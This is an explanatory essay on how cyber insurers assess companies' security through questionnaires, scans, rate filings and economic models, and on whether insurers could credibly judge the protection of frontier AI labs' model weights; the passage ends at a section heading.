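# Cyber insurance underwriting as a way to verify security effort, with frontier AI labs as the test case

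## How cyber insurers judge a company's security

Cyber insurance pays a company for losses that follow from attacks on its computer systems, in return for a yearly premium. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, put worldwide premiums at about $16 billion a year. Before selling a policy, the insurer has to decide whether to cover the applicant, on what terms and at what price. Insurers call this decision underwriting, and part of it is a judgement of how well the applicant protects itself. Trout and colleagues see a public use in that judgement. Companies often need insurance to do business at all, so an insurer that turns careless applicants away acts as a gatekeeper, and it loses its own money when it judges them wrongly. (Their lead author works for a company that insures AI systems, so the argument is also a business case.)

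A cyber policy usually has two parts, and *Cyber Insurance*, a US Federal Trade Commission guide for businesses, lists what each covers. First-party cover pays the policyholder's own costs, including investigators, data recovery, income lost while systems are down, extortion, letters to affected customers, and legal advice on whom the company must notify. Third-party cover pays for claims that others make against the policyholder, including settlements, court costs and the expense of answering regulators. The policyholder pays a fixed first part of each loss, the deductible, and the insurer pays the rest up to a limit. Exclusions remove some kinds of loss from cover, including those from certain attacks by states. These terms affect what an insurer tries to find out, because it has little reason to study a loss that it will never have to pay.

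### Why an insurer wants to look

Insurance can make a company less careful because someone else bears the loss. Economists call this moral hazard. Suppose a monitoring service costs $50,000 a year and would cut a company's expected annual losses by $80,000. Without insurance, the company would buy it. Now suppose an insurer bears nine-tenths of any loss and charges the same premium whether or not the company has the service. The service would then save the company only $8,000, so the company wouldn't buy it. A premium discount of more than $42,000 would make the purchase worthwhile again. The insurer could afford that, since the service would save it $72,000 in expected claims, provided it could check that the company had the service running.

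Real policies leave more of the loss with the insured company. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that insurance covers only 28 per cent of losses in the average breach, so the company should still have much of its incentive to prevent one.

The other problem, adverse selection, arises before the sale. Riskier companies tend to buy more cover when the insurer cannot tell them apart from safer ones. If two applicants look identical on paper, but one has expected claims of $20,000 a year and the other $100,000, the insurer has to charge each about $60,000 to break even. The safer company sees that it would be overpaying and goes without insurance. The riskier one buys the policy, leaving the insurer with an expected loss of $40,000 a year. In a larger market, raising the premium to cover that loss drives away the next-safest customers.

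Adverse selection and moral hazard both give the insurer a reason to observe security effort, meaning what a company actually does and spends to prevent breaches. A careful assessment before the sale is enough to counter adverse selection, but moral hazard requires continued monitoring, because the temptation to cut corners begins once the company is insured. *SoK*, a survey of research on cyber insurance by Dambra, Bilge and Balzarotti, says that periodic reassessment after the sale sets cyber policies apart from most other insurance, and gives moral hazard as one reason for it.

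### One company's policy, from submission to claim

Calder Freight, a fictional haulage and warehousing company with 600 employees, wants a cyber policy. Its experience mostly follows what twelve UK insurance professionals told Nurse, Axon and colleagues (2020) for *The Data that Drives Cyber Insurance*. The researchers asked them in a focus group, sponsored by the insurer AXIS, what they learn about a client at each stage.

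Calder's broker sends insurers a submission with the company's turnover, headcount, sector, number of personal records and past losses. Insurers in the focus group used headcount to estimate how large a company's computer systems are and how many people might click on a malicious link. They used sector to identify which regulations apply. One participant guessed that sector, turnover, employees and customers determine 80 per cent of the price. If that is roughly right, most of Calder's premium depends on facts unrelated to its security effort. Past losses are more closely related to that effort, since they show how Calder coped when something went wrong.

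The company next fills in a questionnaire. The Association of British Insurers (ABI) says insurers typically ask whether the company uses multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity on top of a password), whether it applies software patches regularly, and how often it tests its backups. Calder's IT manager fills in the form, so the insurer learns only what Calder believes about its own security, or what it wants the insurer to believe. Policyholders often give wrong answers, according to Trout and colleagues, sometimes by mistake and sometimes on purpose. Badly designed questions can also produce misleading answers. Nurse and colleagues give the example of a yes-or-no question about quarterly penetration tests, in which hired specialists try to break in. A company that tests every month might feel obliged to tick "no". Longer forms would help, but buyers dislike them and can go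 to another insurer.

While Calder is still typing its answers, the insurer can run an external scan. Vendors such as BitSight and SecurityScorecard automatically check a company's internet-facing systems and give it a security rating. The scan is valuable because it does not depend on Calder's word, but it cannot see inside the network, so it cannot show whether the backups would restore or whether a warehouse clerk shares a password. Trout and colleagues describe how, over the past decade, insurers have come to rely more on such scans, which take minutes, and less on manual assessment. Insurers still manually assess large clients with complicated risks.

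Calder sits between the two, so the underwriter asks for a call with its chief information security officer, the executive in charge of security. The underwriter would probably have judged a much smaller company on the form and the scan alone. On the call, the underwriter listens for rigour and for whether the answers refer to current technology or to technology from ten years ago. One member of the focus group held that "the unquantifiable stuff is at least as important as the quantifiable stuff". That may be true, but the call gives the insurer only an experienced underwriter's impression of the officer, which may reflect the quality of the company's security or only the officer's fluency.

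The underwriter might also ask for a recent penetration test report. A breach specialist in the focus group wanted such reports but doubted that insurers could fully trust tests they had not commissioned. Lawyers may also influence what the reports say, at least in the United States. Several told Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, in interviews for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, that they tried to stop security assessments from making a client look bad, because an opponent could use the document in a later lawsuit. One had told the testers to leave a terrible report in draft.

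Insurers in the focus group said that they usually accept a risk unless it is clearly unacceptable, and put protective measures in place. Calder's insurer then quotes a policy with a high deductible, on the condition that Calder require multi-factor authentication for every remote login within sixty days. If the insurer asks for proof, it learns whether Calder can carry out one specific task. The insurer relies less on statistics to set the price than a car insurer would. Dambra and colleagues explain that claims records are scarce, because victims have good reason to keep quiet, and that the records quickly become outdated as methods of attack change.

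Insurers learn little about a client's security while a policy is running, which is when moral hazard would arise. The focus group reported gathering little or no data before renewal. Policies normally oblige the client to report an acquisition only above a threshold, which one underwriter put at about 15 per cent of revenue. If Calder, six months into its policy, bought a small payments company that added 3 per cent to its revenue and a large store of card details, it would not have to tell the insurer. The underwriter's own example was a university that buys a payment processor. The focus group's account differs from the continuing reassessment that Dambra and colleagues describe, most likely because practice varied between insurers and lagged behind the theory.

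At renewal, even large clients often send back a form that covers only changes to the business and claims in the past year, one underwriter said. Calder answers truthfully that it has changed nothing in its security. The underwriter considered such an answer bad news, because attackers improve and a company that doesn't change becomes less secure against them, so its premium ought to rise. A colleague objected that no insurer could sustain the increase. The underwriter conceded that a rival would write the policy at last year's price, so an insurer can know that a client has made too little effort and still be unable to charge more for it.

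In the second year, criminals encrypt Calder's files and demand a ransom. The insurer can now ask nearly anything. Claims staff compare Calder's questionnaire answers with what it was really doing, and the specialists who clean up after the attack can reconstruct how the attackers got in. According to the focus group, insurers learn the most at this point.

American evidence makes that look optimistic. *Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023), which drew on 69 interviews with investigators, insurers, lawyers and others, found that the insurer's emergency hotline typically leads to a law firm, which recommends investigators from an approved list and passes on their findings mostly by word of mouth. One of the largest US cyber insurers saw a written forensic report in fewer than 5 per cent of claims. About half of the lawyers whom Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed routinely told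 investigators not to write a final report. The insurer hears enough to decide whether the policy covers the loss and how much to pay, but it may never find out which safeguard failed. A minority of underwriters complained to Woods and colleagues about this. Lawyers seem to be less central outside the United States, which may partly explain the difference.

### Controls, working controls and the chance of a breach

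Calder's insurer now has different kinds of evidence. Some of it, including most of the questionnaire, shows that controls exist. A control is any safeguard, such as a firewall, a backup or a training course.

A company can have security controls that don't work. A security specialist in Nurse and colleagues' focus group described a company with an automated training programme whose staff fall for more fake phishing emails each time they are tested. The company can still truthfully tell an insurer that it trains its staff. It has evidence of the problem, such as the failure rates, but the people who hold such evidence are often the security managers it would embarrass.

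An insurer bases its price on the chance of a breach and its likely cost. Good controls lower that chance, but nobody can observe it directly, and a company's record is a poor substitute because luck plays so large a part. If a careful company has a 2 per cent chance of a breach each year and a careless one has a 6 per cent chance, about 90 per cent of careful companies will go five years without a breach, but so will about 73 per cent of careless ones. Five clean years are therefore weak evidence of which kind Calder is. An insurer with a thousand policyholders of each kind would expect about 20 breaches a year among the careful companies and 60 among the careless ones. It could hardly miss that difference, but only if it already knew which companies were which.

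Attackers also choose their victims, so a bank that attracts more and better criminals than a haulage company may suffer more breaches despite having far better defences. Some losses arrive through a supplier. Dambra and colleagues mention that an attack on DynDNS, a company that helps direct internet traffic, affected more than sixty of its customers, whatever their own precautions. *SoK*, Woods and Böhme's survey of studies of cyber harm, reports that signs of better security help to explain who gets compromised once a study accounts for the threat a company faces and how exposed it is, especially when the study combines several of them. Simple comparisons that leave out threat and exposure can make it appear that companies which spend more on security, or update their software, suffer more compromises.

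The evidence therefore has some value, but an insurer can set a profitable price from a company's sector and turnover while knowing very little about its security effort, so the insurer's commercial success doesn't prove that it can judge that effort.

### Why frontier labs raise the stakes

For a haulage company, most of this is a private matter between the buyer and the insurer, but it is less so for frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models. Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research organisation RAND, points out that running a stolen model costs far less than training one. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, while a thief with the weights would need little beyond computing power, at an estimated half a cent or less per 750 words or so, and would escape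 the developer's restrictions and monitoring.

Models have become much more capable since then. According to Trout and colleagues, in April 2026 the lab Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which can find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser, and at first restricted access so that defenders could patch their systems. Anyone who stole the model's weights could get around such a restriction, and much of the harm would fall on people with no connection to the lab.

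RAND's report sorts security into five levels, according to the attackers that a system can probably stop.

| Level | Attackers the system should withstand |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random |
| SL2 | Most professional attackers who act opportunistically, with moderate effort or no particular target |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders, such as a disgruntled employee |
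| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies, which can mount more than a hundred a year |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states, which mount only a handful |

These definitions are in terms of working controls. RAND also lists the minimum controls it thinks each level requires, and these increase steeply, from two independent layers of security at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. The experts it consulted largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. Breach records do little to settle the disagreement because, as many national security experts told RAND, the great majority of attacks by well-resourced states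 never become public.

Governments and the public therefore have a reason to want an accurate assessment of a lab's security, and the lab's own word is a weak basis for one. Several labs have published policies that promise stronger security for more dangerous models, but outsiders cannot easily tell what level of security a given set of measures achieves, and a lab cannot responsibly publish every detail of its defences. An inspector could address this problem by examining the defences in confidence and reporting only a verdict. Insurers already do something similar for companies like Calder, and they can lose money if they judge wrongly. Could a private insurer assess a frontier lab well enough that other people should rely on the result?

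## What economic models say an insurer can learn and change

Long before anyone sold cyber insurance, economists studied a simpler form of this problem. They asked what an insurer can do when it cannot see how much care a customer takes to avoid a loss. Their models help show how much an insurer would have to see before its judgement could change a company's behaviour, and when checking would be worth the expense to the insurer.

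### Care that the insurer cannot see

Shavell (1979), in *On Moral Hazard and Insurance*, analysed how an insurer's ability to observe a customer's care affects the cover it offers. An insurer that could observe care for free would write the precautions into the policy and cover the whole loss. An insurer that cannot observe care has to leave part of the loss with the customer, so that the customer has a reason to avoid it. If the insurer can observe care at a cost, it has to weigh that cost against the value of fuller cover.

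The monitoring service from the previous section costs $50,000 a year and cuts expected losses by $80,000. If the insurer cannot check whether the company has the service, a company that cares only about averages will buy it only when the company bears at least five-eighths of any loss, because five-eighths of $80,000 is $50,000. The insurer can therefore cover at most three-eighths if it wants the company to buy the service. If the insurer could check, it could cover the whole loss, and the value of checking depends on how much the company values that extra cover.

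Parra and Winter (2023), in *Optimal Insurance Contracts under Moral Hazard*, survey the best contracts for when an insurer can't observe the policyholder's care. If care makes a loss less likely but does not affect its size, the policy should have a deductible. If care affects only the size of the loss, the insurer should cover small losses in full and large ones in part. Security effort affects both, since multi-factor authentication keeps attackers out and tested backups shorten the disruption once they are in. Real cyber policies have both a deductible and a limit, which roughly fits these results.

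These terms give a company a reason to take care, but the insurer still has to check whether the company did.

### Companies whose security affects one another

A breach at one company can give attackers a way into others. *Competitive Cyber-Insurance and Internet Security* (Shetty, Schwartz and colleagues, 2010) models this effect, and Shetty's doctoral thesis, *Design of Network Architectures* (2010), sets out a version of the model in full. All companies are identical, and each one's chance of a breach is its own vulnerability multiplied by the average vulnerability of the network. A company with a vulnerability of 0.4 in a network that averages 0.3 has a 12 per cent chance of a breach. Without insurance, companies put too little effort into security, because each ignores the protection it gives to the others. In this model, a little more effort is worth twice as much to the whole network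 as to the company that makes it.

Shetty and colleagues then add competing insurers that cannot see anyone's security. Under most assumptions about costs and losses, no market forms. When a market does form, policies cover only a small part of the damage, and security is worse than without insurance.

More surprisingly, perfect information doesn't fix this. When insurers can see and enforce security at no cost, companies get full cover and are better off, but security is still worse than with no insurance unless the possible damage is small compared with a company's wealth. Shetty attributes this to insurers free-riding on each other. An insurer that demanded more effort would make the network safer for its rivals' customers too, but only its own customers would pay for that effort, and a rival could win them over with a laxer contract. Shetty therefore suggests a rule that sets a minimum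 level of security in every insurance contract.

*Designing Cyber Insurance Policies* (Khalili, Naghizadeh and Liu, 2018) reaches a more hopeful result for a different market. It assumes a single profit-maximising insurer and companies that are free to decline its offer. Before the sale, the insurer screens each company by questionnaire, scan or audit. The screening score equals the company's true effort plus a random error, and a better score lowers the premium.

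For a company on its own, more accurate screening increases the insurer's profit and, under fairly mild conditions, the company's effort. But even with perfect screening, effort never rises above the level the company would choose without insurance. An uninsured company spends partly out of fear of a ruinous year. Insurance removes that fear, and an insurer with perfect screening asks only for effort that reduces average losses by at least as much as it costs. If the company's breaches hurt nobody else, the drop in effort may be sensible.

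The result can change when two companies protect each other. Without insurance, each makes less effort because it relies on the other's. An insurer that covers both can require more effort from each, and charge each for the assurance that the other will also make that effort. Khalili and colleagues call this selling commitment. The table shows what their formulas give for the figures used in some of their simulations. Effort is in arbitrary units, and each unit protects a company's partner half as much as it protects the company itself.

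| | Effort of a company on its own | Effort of each of two linked companies |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance | 1.63 | 1.08 |
| Insurance without screening | 1.05 | 0.93 |
| Insurance with perfect screening | 1.24 | 1.16 |

For the linked companies, insurance without screening cuts effort by about 14 per cent, and insurance with perfect screening raises it by about 7 per cent. This modest gain depends on the insurer having no competitors. If one company refuses to join, the insurer can offer the other a generous policy that requires little effort, and the company that refused must then protect itself alone. An insurer with rivals would struggle to make that threat work. Khalili and colleagues leave competitive markets to future research, but Shetty's result gives reason to expect that competition would undo much of the gain.

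Most of the literature is closer to Shetty's view. *Modeling and Pricing Cyber Insurance* (2022), a survey, reports that most papers find insurance gives companies no extra incentive to protect themselves, and it mentions fines, compulsory insurance and minimum investment levels as possible remedies. One exception is *On the Role of Risk Perceptions in Cyber Insurance Contracts* (2022), which gives conditions under which insurance increases a customer's spending on protection. One condition is that the insurer estimates the harm from attacks better than the customer does, which seems plausible for a small haulage company but less so for a company with its own large security team.

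### What a noisy questionnaire is worth

A hypothetical market can illustrate how accurate an assessment has to be. Half the firms are careful and have a 2 per cent chance of a breach each year, and the other half are careless and have a 4 per cent chance. A breach costs $10 million, and the insurer pays all of it. If the insurer can't tell which firms are careful, it charges every firm $300,000 a year, the average expected loss.

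The insurer now introduces a questionnaire that 90 per cent of careful firms and 60 per cent of careless firms pass. Out of 100 firms, 45 careful and 30 careless ones pass. Careful firms make up 60 per cent of this group, and the group's average breach chance is 2.8 per cent. The other 5 careful and 20 careless firms fail, and their average breach chance is 3.6 per cent. Fair premiums are therefore $280,000 after a pass and $360,000 after a fail, a difference of $80,000.

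A careless firm that becomes careful raises its chance of passing from 60 to 90 per cent. On average this saves it 0.3 × $80,000, or $24,000 a year, while expected losses fall by $200,000. The insurer gets nearly all the benefit. If being careful costs $100,000 a year, the firm will stay careless, even though it and the insurer together would be $100,000 better off if it changed.

A better test increases the reward quickly:

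| Careful firms that pass | Careless firms that pass | Premium after a pass | Premium after a fail | Yearly reward for becoming careful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | $280,000 | $360,000 | $24,000 |
| 90% | 30% | $250,000 | $375,000 | $75,000 |
| 95% | 10% | $219,000 | $389,000 | $145,000 |
| 100% | 0% | $200,000 | $400,000 | $200,000 |

A more accurate test makes careful firms more likely to pass relative to careless ones. It also increases the premium saving from a pass, because the insurer trusts the result more. A mediocre test does little of either, so the first questionnaire gives the firm only 12 per cent of the benefit of its own effort. These figures assume that half of firms are careful. If 90 per cent were, the insurer would attribute many failures to bad luck, the premium gap between passing and failing would shrink, and the reward under the first questionnaire would drop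 to about $14,000.

If the insurer ignored the questionnaire and simply charged more after a breach, firms would have little reason to be careful. Becoming careful lowers a firm's yearly chance of a breach by only two percentage points, so a $100,000 surcharge gives it an incentive worth $2,000. To match the full $200,000 benefit, the surcharge would have to be $10 million, and the firm would in effect have no insurance. *Effective Premium Discrimination for Designing Cyber Insurance Policies with Rare Losses* (Khalili, Zhang and Liu, 2019) proves the stronger result that as breaches become very rare and very costly, higher premiums after a claim have no effect on effort. Screening before the sale can still work if it is accurate enough and the insurer expects large enough losses. The paper also suggests screening again during the policy, with a penalty if the result gets worse, since a firm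 might relax once it has its discount.

The example also assumes that firms answer honestly. A careless firm that lies can collect the $80,000 difference without improving its security. *Post-Incident Audits on Cyber Insurance Discounts* (Panda, Woods and colleagues, 2019) models an insurer that doesn't check the answers when it sells the policy. After a breach, the insurer can pay for an audit and refuse the claim if the firm misreported its security.

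In the invented market, this threat would cost little to maintain. A lying firm has a 4 per cent chance of a breach. If the insurer audits one claim in five and always catches a lie, the firm faces an expected penalty of 4 per cent × 20 per cent × $10 million, or $80,000, which cancels its gain from lying. But once firms are honest, each audit costs the insurer money and finds nothing, so the insurer is tempted to stop. Panda and colleagues note that in models of fraud, insurers usually do best to audit at random. The insurer must also be able to find the truth when it audits, which is hard where lawyers keep forensic findings out of writing.

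Audits after a breach also do little to help an outsider judge whether a company is secure today, because in any one year 96 per cent of the careless firms would have no breach and so no audit.

### Inspection costs and laxer rivals

An insurer with a poor questionnaire might try to compensate with a bigger discount. If care raises a firm's chance of passing by only 0.3, the insurer would need a premium gap of about $667,000 to give the firm the full $200,000 incentive. It could break even by charging $133,000 after a pass and $800,000 after a fail. But a rival could offer $400,000 to the firms that failed, whose expected losses average $360,000, and take all of them at a profit. The first insurer would keep the firms that passed, which pay $133,000 each but have expected losses of $280,000. Competition therefore limits the premium gap to roughly the difference in expected losses between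 firms that fail and firms that pass, which here is $80,000.

The alternative is better evidence. Suppose an inspection costs $40,000 per applicant and has the accuracy shown in the third row of the table, passing 95 per cent of careful firms and 10 per cent of careless ones. A careful firm's average premium would fall from $288,000 to about $228,000, so it would gladly pay for the inspection. A careless firm would pay about $60,000 more than before and would prefer an insurer that checks less. That insurer would end up with the worse risks, but because breaches are rare, it might take years to notice. Meanwhile, the insurer that inspects would lose business. The underwriter in the previous section who could not raise a client's premium faced much the same problem.

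Rivals can also use the inspection's result without paying for it. To recover its costs, the insurer must charge a firm that passes the inspection at least $259,000, and the firm's broker can show that quote to other insurers. A rival that infers from the low price that the firm passed can offer $240,000, skip the inspection and expect to make about $21,000. An insurer that expects to spend $40,000 on an inspection and then lose the customer won't inspect.

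The insurer could recover the cost of the inspection by charging the applicant a separate fee, whether or not the applicant buys a policy. But an applicant who pays the inspector may shop around for a lenient one. *The Economics of Cyber Risk Transfer* (Woods, 2019) gives the example of the Common Criteria, a certification scheme for security products, which encouraged vendors to look for the most lenient evaluator. An inspector who must also pay for breaches has more reason to be strict. This is the main attraction of using insurers as inspectors, but price competition weakens it.

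### Insurers as private regulators

Legal scholars disagree about how far insurers can take over the work of a safety regulator. Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012), in *Outsourcing Regulation*, are optimistic. Private insurers in several areas already collect the information a regulator needs to set standards, check conduct and verify outcomes, and Ben-Shahar and Logue argue that insurers could do better than government at giving people reasons to be careful. In a condensed version for the Cato Institute, they add that government regulators have no general advantage in information and are not paid for performance.

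Ben-Shahar and Logue give home insurance as one example. They point out that most buyers cannot judge how well a house would withstand high winds, fire or an earthquake, and that the US federal government leaves most household risk unregulated. Insurers fill part of the gap. Home insurance is an imperfect comparison for cyber insurance because, as Panda and colleagues observe, builders put up a building once, to a code, while a company's computer systems change continually. A report on a network can therefore be wrong by the following month, while an inspector's report on a roof may stay accurate for years.

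In *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), Abraham and Schwarcz accept that insurers sometimes reduce harm. But they argue that the usual tools against moral hazard, such as deductibles and risk-based premiums, mostly limit damage that insurance itself causes, and that insurers find it much harder to push risk below what it would be without insurance. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, cites them for several ways insurers fail. Some underprice risk to gain market share, and some even encourage policyholders to tick boxes or hide information to avoid liability.

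The single-company model of Khalili and colleagues supports Abraham and Schwarcz, since even perfect screening leaves effort no higher than it would be without insurance. Their model of linked companies is compatible with Ben-Shahar and Logue's view, because companies in that model make too little effort when uninsured. Much of the dispute therefore depends on how badly companies behave without insurance. Trout, whose employer insures AI systems, builds a general framework on this point. In it, insurers have the most potential to reduce harm where something other than insurance already keeps care too low, but their efforts must outweigh the moral hazard that the cover creates.

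Insurance can lead to more precautions when a company could cause more harm than it can pay for. A company with $20 million in assets that might do $100 million of damage to others can lose only $20 million. An insurer that covers $60 million of the damage has more at stake, and so more reason to insist on precautions. But the company has little reason to buy that much cover, since most of it would protect other people. Trout therefore favours compulsory insurance in some cases, including for catastrophic harm from frontier AI.

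An insurer can also judge security well without regulating it effectively. Even if competition keeps the insurer from acting on an accurate assessment, others could learn from that assessment if the insurer were willing to share it. Price competition is then a problem mainly because it discourages the insurer from paying for a thorough assessment.

### What the models take as given

All these results depend on numbers the modeller chose. Khalili and colleagues assume that the insurer knows how losses fall as effort rises, how risk-averse each company is, and how large its own screening errors are. Panda and colleagues assume that audits are accurate. In the invented market, the insurer knew that careless firms have twice the breach risk of careful ones and that 60 per cent of careless firms pass the questionnaire. A real insurer could measure that pass rate only if it had another way to tell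 which firms were careless.

Breach records could help, but breaches are rare. Woods cites research that found fewer than 0.3 per cent of firms in most industries had an incident each year. Woods also calculates that a controlled trial of a security product that halved the rate of attacks would need more than 8,600 organisations.

Even in the invented market, which has far more breaches than that, evidence would accumulate slowly. The insurer would need to observe about 21,000 policies for a year each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting, at the usual standard of statistical significance, the difference between a 2.8 per cent breach rate among firms that pass the questionnaire and a 3.6 per cent rate among those that fail. An insurer with 2,000 policyholders would need more than ten years to gather that much data, and by then both the questionnaire and the attacks would have changed.

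## What application forms, price filings and interviews show

The models in the previous section assume that an insurer has a test of security and charges less to companies that pass it. Researchers have checked how well this describes real insurers by collecting application forms, reading the price formulas that insurers file with US regulators, and interviewing underwriters.

### From site visits to questionnaires

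Early cyber insurers sometimes inspected their applicants closely. *The Evolution of Cyberinsurance*, by Majuca, Yurcik and Kesan, traces the market from the first "hacker insurance" policies of 1998 to 2005. An applicant might answer about 250 questions and attach its written security policy, the results of intrusion tests and the CVs of its senior officers. Assessors then inspected the premises, scanned the network for weaknesses and reviewed the firewalls. Two such assessments offered around 2000 cost about $20,000 and $25,000.

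Majuca and colleagues put the premium at between $5,000 and $60,000 for each $1 million of cover, so a company buying $1 million of cover at the lowest rate would have paid at least four times as much for the assessment as for the insurance. They argue that rigorous assessments solved the problem of adverse selection, but they support this by describing the procedure, not with data on how often the inspected companies later made claims. They also report that some insurers had already simplified the process because buyers might find a full inspection onerous. One switched to an online questionnaire, and AIG, a large American insurer, used an online application and a remote evaluation before any physical inspection.

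Site visits were rare by the late 2010s, at least in London. For the Oxford thesis cited in the previous section, Woods recruited insurers from the Lloyd's of London market through a broker. Eleven supplied their application forms, nine gave hour-long interviews, and nine filled in a survey about how they regularly assessed applicants.

| Method | Insurers using it regularly, out of nine |
|---|---|
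| Application form | 8 |
| Phone call with the IT team | 7 |
| External intelligence | 4 |
| Automatic risk assessment tools | 3 |
| Phone call with the board | 2 |
| On-site audit | 1 |

The interviewees saw on-site audits as expensive and intrusive, so these insurers got most of their information about an applicant's security from the applicant, in writing or over the phone.

### What the forms cover

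Woods, Agrafiotis and colleagues (2017), in *Mapping the coverage of security controls in cyber insurance proposal forms*, searched the web for forms from UK and US insurers and brokers. They found 24, dating from 2008 to 2016, and compared the questions with two lists of good security practice. One was ISO/IEC 27002, an international standard that covers topics ranging from staff vetting to supplier contracts. The other was the Center for Internet Security's CIS Critical Security Controls, a more technical list of twenty measures in order of priority.

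Both lists divide their main headings into narrower controls, and the researchers counted how many forms had a question on each. "Have your systems been subject to a third party security audit?", for example, counted towards the ISO control on security reviews. The matching took some judgement. One insurer's question about passwords of at least seven characters did not count towards the CIS control, which calls for passwords longer than fourteen. Because the ISO controls are more general, the method makes the forms look closer to the ISO standard.

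| Subject | Forms with a question about it, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Protection from malware | 23 |
| Legal and contractual compliance | 22 |
| Backups | 19 |
| Encryption | 18 |
| Business continuity plan | 15 |
| Incident response | 8 |
| Security training for staff | 8 |
| Inventory of authorised devices and software | 0 |
| Control of administrator accounts | 0 |

The zeros are surprising because the Center for Internet Security lists these controls among the first an organisation should adopt. A company can't patch a server it doesn't know it has, and an intruder with an administrator account can often switch off the other defences. One form mentioned administrator rights, but only for social media accounts. Coverage of the popular subjects was also shallow. Under malware, insurers asked about antivirus software and system updates, but not about the other six measures on the center's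 list, such as searching network traffic for malicious programs.

Woods and colleagues offer some innocent explanations. Insurers may leave technical detail for a later call, and a company that truthfully says it runs antivirus software on every machine probably has some kind of inventory. But they also suggest that insurers concentrate on the losses they will have to pay for during the policy, which usually lasts a year. Backups reduce the cost of an attack immediately, while better software development may take years to reduce losses. The types of cover the researchers list did not include theft of intellectual property, so insurers had little reason to ask how well a company guarded its secrets. A frontier lab's model weights are such a secret, so a form designed around insured losses could miss the theft that outsiders worry about most.

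*Content analysis of cyber insurance policies* (Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues, 2019), a larger American study, found similar gaps in 235 sets of documents that insurers filed with regulators in New York, Pennsylvania and California between 2007 and 2017. The documents contained 34 different security questionnaires, with a median of 26 questions and a maximum of almost 70. The researchers sorted the questions into 118 topics. Insurers focused most on the amount and type of sensitive data the applicant held, with particular detail on payment cards. Few asked about the applicant's computer systems.

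Only one questionnaire had a question about the security budget, perhaps the most direct question an insurer can ask about security effort. Many covered whether the company had a security or privacy policy, but seldom what the policy said. A company could truthfully answer "yes" after adding its name to a downloaded template.

### How much the answers move the price

US insurers that sell through the regulated, or "admitted", market must also file the formula they use to set premiums. Romanosky and colleagues found 69 different sets of formulas and tables, known as rate schedules. In 39 of them, the answers to security questions affected the price. Another 11 adjusted for things like company size and the amount of cover, but not for security. The remaining 19 used flat rates, four of them with a basic grouping by hazard.

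A flat rate is easy to calculate. In slides on the same project, published by the FTC, Romanosky and colleagues describe an insurer that covered small businesses against computer attacks. It assumed that 0.20 per cent of customers would make a claim and that an average claim would cost $49,800, so it expected to pay out $99.60 per customer. It divided this by 0.65, to keep 35 per cent of the premium as a profit margin, and charged every customer $153, regardless of their security.

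The more elaborate schedules start with a base rate and multiply it by a series of factors. With a few factors for optional cover left out, one Californian insurer's formula was:

premium = base rate × limit × deductible × type of data × security infrastructure × governance and compliance × payment card controls × past claims

For an ordinary customer, each factor after the base rate is close to 1, although the factor for the limit can be much higher. Suppose that Calder Freight, the fictional haulage company from the first section, has $80 million in assets and wants $5 million of cover. In the tables reproduced in the slides, the base rate for companies of that size is $5,000 and the factor for that limit is 2.987. If every other factor is 1, Calder pays $5,000 × 2.987, or $14,935. The next table shows how much the premium changes when one thing changes and the rest stay the same. That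 table may combine tables from different insurers, so it illustrates the method and doesn't show prices that anyone quoted.

| What changes | Lowest premium | Highest premium |
|---|---|---|
| Assets, from $80 million to $100 billion | $14,935 | $134,415 |
| Limit, from $1 million to $25 million | $5,000 | $44,625 |
| Industry, with factors from 0.85 to 1.20 | $12,695 | $17,922 |
| Two answers about security policy, with factors from 0.80 to 1.20 | $11,948 | $17,922 |

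Security affects the price slightly more than industry does here, and far less than size does. The two questions in the last row are whether the company has an information security policy and whether it reviews that policy at least once a year. The underwriter chooses a factor between 0.80 and 0.90 if both answers are yes, and between 1.10 and 1.20 if both are no. Calder could therefore save up to $5,974 a year by writing a security policy and reviewing it annually.

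Several security factors together could create a strong incentive. If three each ranged from 0.80 to 1.20, the best applicant would pay $7,647 and the worst $25,808. The schedules Woods examined, from 26 filings in California, suggest that the rewards were usually smaller. Some of these insurers charged their largest customers 100 times as much as their smallest, while an underwriter's view of a particular group of security controls changed the price by up to about 25 per cent. One insurer asked ten security questions, each worth around 5 per cent, and a company had to answer all ten satisfactorily to get 25 per cent off.

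In dollars, this can be very little. Woods works through another insurer's price for a retailer with $50 million in revenue that wants $1 million of cover and a $25,000 deductible. The insurer multiplies a base rate of $5,225 by 0.95 for the deductible and by 1 for each of the other factors, so the premium is $4,964. Moving the retailer into the riskiest class of business that Woods lists would raise the premium to $9,456. If a good answer to a security question cut the premium by 5 per cent, the retailer would save $248 a year. Almost every security measure costs more than that, so a company that buys one must have reasons other than the discount.

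These filings are least informative about the kind of customer a frontier lab would be. In most of the schedules in Woods's sample, prices for the largest companies were available only on request. Insurers also face fewer of these rules when they sell outside the admitted market, and some observers think a sizeable share of US cyber insurance is sold there.

### Where the numbers came from

Outsiders could still learn something about security from a discount if insurers had calculated the discount from claims. In 56 of the filings that Romanosky and colleagues read, the insurer explained to the regulator how it had set its prices. Several insurers took the frequency and cost of attacks from published surveys. Others relied on their underwriters' judgement or looked at what competitors charged. One had no claims of its own from the past three years. Another used ten years of trends from fiduciary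 liability insurance, which covers people who manage money for others, because it expected cyber claims to develop in a similar way.

The slides sum up the practice of copying competitors as "We're using someone else's guess." People in the industry told the researchers that this was common and appropriate, and it may be the best an insurer can do with a new product. But it makes agreement between insurers weak evidence that they are right. Woods, Moore and Simpson estimated the size of cyber losses from the prices in 26 insurers' filings. If some of those insurers copied their prices, the estimate draws on fewer than 26 independent opinions.

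Prices may have improved since then. Regulators told at least one insurer to keep separate records of its cyber claims and review its rates every year. Still, Romanosky repeated in slides from 2022 the conclusion that insurers don't know which controls reduce risk the most.

### What underwriters say they do

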